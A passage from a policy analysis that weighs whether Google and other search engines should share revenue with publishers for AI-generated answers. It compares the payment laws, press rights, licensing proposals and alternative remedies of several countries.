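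Google also threatened to remove news but settled with the government. Draft rules would have based Google's payment on 4% of its estimated Canadian search revenue, and the government estimated that payment at C$172 million a year. Google instead agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. In return, the broadcasting regulator exempted it from bargaining under the act for five years from October 2024. A non-profit body distributes the money. Private broadcasters get up to 30% and the public broadcaster up to 7%. The rest goes to newspapers and online outlets, mostly in proportion to the number of journalists they employ.

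Google's payment is the clearest price published under any of these laws, but it came from a political settlement and does not measure what news adds to search. The act's definition of making news available is broad enough that it might cover AI answers in Google Search, but the payment is fixed, so it doesn't rise when those answers use more articles or send publishers fewer visits. Paying by the number of journalists rewards reporting jobs directly and gives publishers no reason to put out more pages just to increase their share. But an outlet whose work appears in thousands of answers earns no more than one with the same number of journalists that Google never cites.

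### The European press right and the French fines

In 2019, the EU gave press publishers their own right over the online use of their material. For two years after publication, online services need the publisher's permission to reproduce it, except for links and "very short extracts". The law does not define that phrase in words or characters, and it leaves the price of permission to negotiation.

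France was the first country to apply the press right, in October 2019. Google announced that it would stop showing extracts of French articles unless publishers allowed them for free, and most publishers agreed because they needed the traffic. In April 2020, the French competition authority ordered Google to negotiate in good faith. It fined the company €500 million in July 2021 for disobeying, then accepted binding promises from it in 2022. The press right allowed publishers to charge for extracts, but they could not get paid until competition law stopped Google from insisting on free use.

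The payments were small compared with the fines. Reuters reported that an agreement in early 2021 gave 121 French publications $76 million over three years. Annual payments ranged from $1.3 million for Le Monde to less than $14,000 for a local paper. The formula depended partly on each publication's online audience. Under such a formula, a publisher can be paid less when AI answers reduce its traffic.

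The French authority fined Google another €250 million in March 2024 for breaking its promises. One reason was that Google had used publishers' content for Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, without telling them. Google had also at first given them no way to refuse without affecting their place in its other services. The authority did not decide whether the press right covers an AI system's use of articles. A Hungarian court put a similar question to the EU's Court of Justice in April 2025, in *Like Company v Google Ireland*, after Gemini summarised a news site's article.

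According to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026), a French press trade association asked the competition authority in August 2026 to force Google to pay for AI Overviews, and the request echoed a July ruling against Meta. This approach has worked for French publishers before. If the authority treats an AI answer as a use covered by the press right, the existing duty to negotiate would give publishers a much quicker route to payment than the Commission's investigation. An answer that restates only the facts would be a difficult case, because the right covers a publication's text and not the news in it.

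### India's proposed licence for AI

India's proposal comes closest to a compulsory revenue share. In December 2025, a government committee suggested that AI developers be allowed to train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access. In exchange, developers would pay a share of the revenue from their AI systems once those systems were commercialised. A government-appointed panel would set the rate, and a central body would collect the money and distribute it to the owners of the works.

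Under the committee's plan, owners could not refuse to let developers use their content. The committee thought that individual negotiation would be too slow and expensive for developers, and that small creators would get little from it. The plan would spare a small publisher, such as a gardening site, the cost of bargaining. By contrast, the British rule lets publishers withhold content but does not guarantee them payment.

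The licence was designed for training. It would cover the model that writes AI answers, but publishers would earn nothing extra each time an answer used a page that Google had fetched for grounding. Legislators could extend the licence to grounding, where use is easier to record. They would then have to decide which of Google's revenue came from AI answers, which is also difficult in private revenue-sharing contracts.

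### How the routes compare

| Route | Speed | Who can use it | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| American competition suits | About a year from Penske's complaint to dismissal | Publishers that can afford to sue | Damages and court orders in principle; neither so far |
| EU competition investigation | No deadline; open for a year | Anyone may complain, but the Commission decides | Control or fairer terms; damages only through later suits |
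| Copyright suits | Usually several years | Owners of text that an AI company has copied closely | Money and control over wording, but not over facts |
| Australian and Canadian payment laws | Weeks to about 18 months after the law passed | News businesses that meet set criteria | Money, but no control |
| EU press right | Under two years to the first large French deal | Press publishers, including magazines | Some money, and control over more than very short extracts |
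| India's proposed licence | Not yet law when proposed in December 2025 | Owners of works used in training | Money, at the cost of control |

The payment laws have gotten money to publishers fastest, partly because they do not require a count of the visits a platform took from each publisher. They also exclude most of the web. The Australian and Canadian laws cover only news, so a site with a guide to weeds would get nothing, although guides are more exposed to AI answers than breaking news is. The European press right could cover a gardening magazine, but generally not a hobbyist's blog.

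Competition law can in principle help every kind of site, because one order can change the terms that Google offers to all of them. A regulator with powers made for the purpose can secure such a change in months, as Britain's CMA did when it imposed its opt-out rule about eight months after finding that Google had strategic market status. Penske's suit took longer to be dismissed, and it left publishers with neither money nor control.

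## The case for and against obliging search engines to share revenue

A compulsory revenue share would require a search engine to pay publishers a set fraction of what its AI answers earn. The amount would not depend on what each site could have negotiated, so even a gardening blog that Google could easily replace would be paid. None of the existing payment laws works this way. Canada's settlement with Google is a fixed sum, India's proposed licence is for training, and the British rule gives publishers control over their pages but no payment.

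Cohen and Davies come close to proposing such a duty. They argue that competition authorities should at least make Google pay licence fees, but they leave the design open. Singh and Scott Morton discuss how a court or regulator could set the price, using American music licensing as a model. Two organisations, ASCAP and BMI, license songs on behalf of the industry, and special courts oversee the rates. For AI answers, a court or commission could set one rate for all publishers or different rates for different kinds of content. Singh and Scott Morton warn that such rates could soon be out of date, and they would have them set by a specialised court that could build up expertise. They discuss this as a remedy for an antitrust violation, but American judges have so far dismissed the publishers' main antitrust claims, so a duty to pay in the United States would probably need a new law.

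### Publishers' work and the ownership of facts

Cohen and Davies imagine a subscription newspaper that spends years investigating an elected official and uncovers wrongdoing. Rival papers report the findings. If the newspaper lets Google use its article, Google can summarise it in an AI answer. If it opts out, Google can take the same facts from the rivals, which get the links and the credit. Either way, the newspaper pays for the investigation while Google keeps many of the readers who want to know about it. Cohen and Davies say a licence fee would let the newspaper profit from its work again.

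Impress and the Independent Media Association, which work with independent British publishers, told the CMA that publishers own their content, so anyone who uses it must ask permission. But copyright does not cover facts, so an answer that reports only the facts in an article may take nothing the publisher owns.

*Groundhog Day for Publishers*, a white paper from the International Center for Law and Economics, argues that courts and legislatures should first decide which uses of a page infringe copyright, and that competition authorities should not require payments in the meantime. It also cites a recent ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice upheld Italy's bargaining rules for news. The court said the rules apply only when a platform uses press publications in a legally relevant way, so they create no general duty to pay.

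However, a legislature can require payment without giving anyone ownership of facts. Britain's Public Lending Right, for example, pays authors when libraries lend their books, although the libraries have already bought them. A similar payment for AI answers would leave everyone free to repeat the news.

Rival papers can rewrite a newspaper's investigation without paying for it, which makes it harder to explain why Google should pay. The best answer is that Google runs the page where the newspaper and its rivals compete for readers, and puts its own summary at the top. That is a good reason to regulate Google's conduct, but it does not show that publishers have earned a share of its revenue. The case for payment therefore depends mostly on whether newspapers would stop doing such investigations without the money.

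### Bargaining power and the benefits of being included

Publishers also argue that they would already be charging for AI answers if they could bargain properly. DMG Media, the publisher of the Daily Mail, told the CMA that Google had long exploited its market power in search. *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services* (Cooper and Arnao, 2026) cites studies in which only a few percent of sites, and in some samples less than 1%, blocked Google's main crawler. These figures fit the claim that publishers depend too heavily on Google to leave, but they would also be low if most publishers were happy with the exchange.

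On the other side, Google has long argued that it compensates publishers by sending them visitors. ICLE cites an earlier case about news in which economists at Brazil's competition authority found that Google sent publishers more traffic than it took from them. The authority reopened that case in 2026, and the case now covers AI Overviews. ICLE also cites a study by Gholami and colleagues, in which people visited more distinct websites as they started using language models.

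These findings do not show that AI answers leave publishers better off. Publishers can gain from Google as a whole and still lose from one of its features, as Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests they do. Even ICLE accepts that the evidence of lost traffic is stronger for AI answers than it was for news extracts. A fair payment should still reflect the visits that citations bring. If AI answers cost a site $4 in lost visits and their links earn it $1, its net loss is $3.

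The argument about bargaining power is convincing for pages that many sites could supply, because each site can charge only for the little that it adds. But it doesn't establish what rate a regulator should set. Google knows best what the pages are worth to it, and little of its information is public. Cooper and Arnao describe an internal Google presentation from 2024 that became public in the American search case. It recommended against giving publishers control over grounding, so that Google could make money from grounding later. Google evidently thought grounding could be valuable, but the presentation, as they describe it, includes no price.

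### The supply of content and the gain to readers

The Public Interest News Foundation, a British charity, told the CMA that trustworthy news would decline unless publishers could withdraw from AI answers. The CMA also expects its rule to improve the quality and availability of what people read online. It called the benefits potentially very large but hard to estimate precisely, while Google said the estimates were too high. These predictions are about giving publishers control, and paying them might have a different effect.

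CCIA, a trade body for technology companies, called the win publishers wanted from the British rule "negative-sum", meaning that others would lose more than publishers gained. Auer and Oliveira Neto (2026) argue in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* that AI answers save people time, and that a publisher that loses visits to a better product has lost to fair competition. They also argue that mistakenly restricting a useful product is worse than leaving a harmful one alone, because high profits attract competitors, while a product that regulators have blocked may never return.

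To show how damaging such a mistake could be, they cite a calculation by the economist John Yun. A technology that improves by 30% a year is nearly 14 times better after ten years, but one that improves by 25% a year is only about nine times better. The arithmetic is right, but they give no evidence that paying publishers would slow AI search's improvement by that much, or at all. AI search could also improve more slowly if publishers stopped producing new material for it to use.

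A revenue share would not necessarily hurt readers either, because it moves money from Google to publishers and can leave the answers in place. Readers would lose only if Google responded by showing fewer or worse answers. Even then the loss might be small, since people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were just as satisfied without AI Overviews.

The claim that payment would preserve content is weak in a different way, because much of the money would go to pages that would exist anyway. Suppose Google paid publishers $100 million a year and 80% of it went to such pages. Only $20 million would support extra work, so Google would spend five dollars for each dollar of it. Nobody has measured the real proportion. The argument is strongest for costly original work, such as investigations and product tests, and weakest for pages that companies or hobbyists would publish without payment.

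### A share of revenue or a fixed fee

Paying publishers a percentage of revenue partly addresses Singh and Scott Morton's worry about outdated rates, because the payment rises when revenue does. The table compares a 25% share with a fixed fee of $5 per thousand answers, starting from the earlier example of $20 in advertising revenue and $4.60 in lost visits.

| Per thousand AI answers | Google's revenue | Fixed fee | 25% share | Value of lost visits |
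|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $20 | $5 | $5.00 | $4.60 |
| Revenue doubles | $40 | $5 | $10.00 | $4.60 |
| Revenue halves | $10 | $5 | $2.50 | $4.60 |
| Lost visits double | $20 | $5 | $5.00 | $9.20 |

The revenue share protects publishers if Google starts earning more from its answers, but not if the answers start displacing more visits. It also gives Google no reason to send visitors back. A charge of 2 cents per displaced visit would address both problems. Google would pay $4.60 per thousand answers at the current loss of 0.23 clicks per answer, and $2.00 if it redesigned the page and cut the loss to 0.10 clicks. However, someone would have to keep measuring displaced visits by hiding AI answers from a random group of users.

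Whatever the rate, the law must define the revenue so that Google can't easily shift money outside the definition. Cooper and Arnao point out that the line between grounding and training is blurred. For instance, it is unclear whether storing a page in a model's memory and reusing it for later questions still counts as grounding. They recommend that publishers' controls cover the results anyone can see on the page, not the technical methods used to produce them. The same approach would suit a revenue share. If the law counted all revenue from pages with an AI answer, it would not matter how Google had produced the answer.

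### Who would get the money

Agarwal and Sen warn that licensing could concentrate money and visibility among large publishers, because small ones lack bargaining power. This is a good objection to private deals but a weaker one to a legal duty that covers every site, since the five most cited hosts in Xu and colleagues' data received only 20% of the citations. The law would need to exclude YouTube, which Google owns, or Google could end up paying part of the money to itself.

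Many small sites would still get very little. If publishers received $5 per thousand answers, a gardening site that earned a fifth of the money from 10,000 answers would get $10. Checking its claim and paying it could cost more than that.

Large publishers could also persuade legislators to write the rules in their favour. The News Media Association, whose members publish about 900 British titles, can argue for them in a consultation, but gardening bloggers have no comparable organisation. Canada and Australia both limited their payment laws to news. Cooper and Arnao note that the British rule also affects libraries, archives and research sites, many of which have no commercial dispute with Google. They urge the CMA not to solve the largest commercial publishers' problems at everyone else's expense.

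A law could make it harder to deal with copies and mass-produced pages. Google can keep the formula in a private contract secret and drop a site it suspects of abuse, but a public body would have to publish its rules and hear appeals. A cap on payments to each site could limit the damage, as the Public Lending Right's cap prevents the most popular authors from taking most of the money. But a company that mass-produces pages could get around a cap by splitting itself into many small sites.

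### Dependence on the company that pays

Agarwal and Sen also fear that licensing could leave publishers financially dependent on Google, and suggest this may be why sites such as Reddit have hesitated to renew their deals. Publishers already depend on Google for visitors. A payment set by law would be safer than a private deal in one way, because Google could not withdraw it after a newspaper published a critical story.

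But a revenue share would give publishers a financial interest in Google's success. Suppose a newspaper got 10% of its income from the share, and Google then lost 20% of its AI revenue to a rival that did not have to pay. The newspaper's income would fall by 2%, so the newspaper would have a reason to want Google to stay dominant, even while its reporters covered competition cases against the company. This conflict of interest would largely disappear if the rival had to pay too.

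Sharing revenue could reduce the risk that AI answers come to rely more on propaganda. Cohen and Davies worry that newspapers that depend on their readers for income will opt out of AI answers, while publishers funded by governments or wealthy owners stay in to spread their views. A revenue share would give commercial newspapers a reason to stay, although publishers of propaganda could claim a share too.

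### A duty that applies only to Google

Auer and Oliveira Neto object that the British rule binds Google but not its AI rivals. A revenue share imposed in the same way would raise Google's costs but not its rivals'. ICLE adds that competition law applies only to companies with market power, so it can do little for publishers when a small AI company summarises their work, or when Google does so in a product that is not dominant.

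A strong objection to making Google alone share revenue is that this would charge the company that sends publishers more visitors and exempt one that sends fewer. ICLE cites a study by Shi, Zhu and Gu in which only 5.2% of ChatGPT conversations led to a click on an outside website, far below the rate for Google searches. If people switched to ChatGPT because of the duty, publishers could lose both visits and payments.

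A general law could avoid this by covering every AI service above a certain size, with an exemption for new companies. But the revenue to be shared would be difficult to define. People pay for ChatGPT to write code and draft letters as well as to answer questions from web pages, so the law would need to estimate how much of each subscription should count. A company that gave its answers away to attract users would owe nothing, no matter how many visits publishers lost as a result.

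### Whether Google would remove the content

Meta blocked news in Canada when the law required it to pay publishers, and Google threatened to do the same. According to Auer and Oliveira Neto, Google also removed clickable maps and some previews from search results in Europe to comply with the Digital Markets Act. They say this made the service slower and more fragmented, with no clear benefit to Google's rivals.

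The effect on publishers depends on what Google removes. In the earlier example, the gardening site that ranks first would lose visits if Google left it out of AI answers, but gain visits if Google stopped showing AI answers altogether. The law should therefore make Google pay for AI answers but not for ordinary links, and should forbid it from punishing a site in the ordinary results.

Google might stop showing some AI answers to avoid sharing revenue. A 25% share would cost it $5 per thousand answers, and the answers may bring in no extra ad revenue, since AI Overviews did not raise the number of clicks on ads in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Google would keep showing the answers only if each was worth more than half a cent to it in other ways, for example by keeping people from moving to ChatGPT.

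Under a revenue share, Google would have little to gain by leaving out individual sites, because it would owe the same total whichever pages it used. This assumes the law would not reduce the total when an answer used fewer sources. A fee for each use would encourage Google to replace pages it had to pay for with free ones.

### How the alternatives compare

Other remedies would deal with different parts of the problem.

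| Remedy | What it could fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | Lack of payment for useful pages | Lost visits |
| Opt-out alone | Use of pages against the owner's wishes | Lost visits and lack of payment |
| Collective negotiation | Low prices for sites that bargain alone | Sites outside any group |
| Levy for a journalism fund | Lack of money for reporting | Losses at other kinds of site |
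| Public funding | Loss of useful content, whatever the cause | Google's terms |
| Design changes | Some of the lost visits | Losses that a better layout cannot prevent |

#### An effective opt-out

The CMA says that if publishers opt out, Google could limit any harm to the quality of its answers by paying for content. Cohen and Davies expect few publishers to opt out, and say that an answer based on second-hand reports may be less accurate. Singh and Scott Morton would require Google to get each publisher's consent first, because small publishers may never find the opt-out setting.

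An opt-out alone would be the best choice if Google's answers became clearly worse when publishers left, and Google then offered ordinary sites enough money to bring them back. It would also do the least harm if the regulator got the facts wrong, because publishers could change their minds. The British consumer organisation Which? (2026) supported the CMA's proposals as first steps but wanted them followed by measures to open up the search market. More competition could make an opt-out more valuable by giving publishers other search engines to rely on.

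#### Collective negotiation

Singh and Scott Morton suggest letting publishers form several bargaining groups, each with no more than 15–20% of the relevant content, traffic or search visibility. American law already lets workers and farmers bargain together. Different groups might have different priorities, with sports sites caring most about live updates, for example, and recipe sites about the long-term reuse of their pages. A single group for the whole industry would have more power, but Singh and Scott Morton fear that established publishers would control it and neglect newer ones.

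How well the groups worked would depend on whether the limit applied to each subject or to the whole web. In the earlier example, ten gardening sites got 5 in total when each bargained alone and 30 when they all bargained together. If the limit applied to gardening content, each group could contain only two of the ten. Suppose that losing one pair would cut the value of Google's answers from 100 to 97. Each pair would then get half of that loss, or 1.5, and the five pairs would get 7.5 in total, only 2.5 more than the sites got alone. If the limit applied to the whole web, all ten could join one group and get the full 30.

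Collective negotiation would be better than a legal rate if groups of publishers could agree on prices within months and small sites could join them cheaply. Negotiation lets publishers and Google use what they already know about the content, which a court would have to learn. A legal rate would be better if Google could answer most questions well without any one group.

#### A levy for a journalism fund

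A levy would charge search and AI companies according to their revenue or size, and an independent fund would spend the money on reporting. Germany has used a similar method for private copying since the 1960s. Makers of recording equipment pay a charge, and collecting societies distribute the money to rights holders without anyone having to record what each person copies.

A levy would avoid having to work out which page contributed to which sentence of an AI answer. The money could support particular investigations or go to publishers according to how many journalists they employ, as Canada's scheme partly does. But most gardening sites would get nothing, and someone would have to decide who counts as a journalist. Governments or large newspapers might try to influence that decision.

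A levy would be better than a revenue share if studies found that news reporting was shrinking while other content survived, or if auditors could not measure contributions reliably. It would be worse if the losses were mainly in guides, reviews and other work outside journalism.

#### Public funding

Governments could instead pay for useful content from general taxes. Canada gives news organisations a tax credit for part of their journalists' wages. In Britain, the BBC uses licence fee money to pay for reporters at local news organisations who cover councils and other public bodies. Under such schemes, no one has to prove that AI answers caused a loss.

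AI Overviews probably explain only part of the fall in publishers' search traffic. If most of the loss comes from chatbots and changing habits, it would be unfair to make Google pay for all of it, and public funding would fit the problem better. The main danger of public funding is that a government could use it to reward friendly newspapers. Clear formulas and independent boards reduce this risk, but a hostile parliament can still cut the budget.

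#### Design changes

Agarwal and Sen suggest making the links in AI answers much more prominent and testing layouts that lead more people to the original pages. Unlike a payment, a visit lets a publisher win a subscriber and learn what its readers like. Design changes would also help sites too small to be worth paying. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* similarly argues that the main harm is the traffic Google keeps for itself rather than its unpaid use of content.

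Google objects that long lists of sources could make its answers worse and even reduce clicks. A regulator could settle this by having Google show several layouts to random groups of users. If one layout restored a large part of the lost clicks without making it slower for people to find what they wanted, it would be better than any payment. If people ignored the links in every layout, publishers would need money instead.

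#### When a revenue share would be better

The case for requiring search engines to share revenue would be strongest if AI answers earned substantial revenue of their own, if they became much worse without publishers' pages, and if no change in layout brought readers back to publishers' sites. Google could test how much the pages matter by generating answers on a subject with and without all the independent sites that cover it.

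The case for obliging search engines to share revenue would also need evidence that the money leads to more good work. A regulator could pay a random selection of eligible sites for two years and compare what they published with the output of similar sites still waiting to join. If the paid sites did more original reporting and testing, the payments would be funding work that readers need. If they published the same pages as before, or many more near-copies, the money would be better spent through a fund with stricter conditions.
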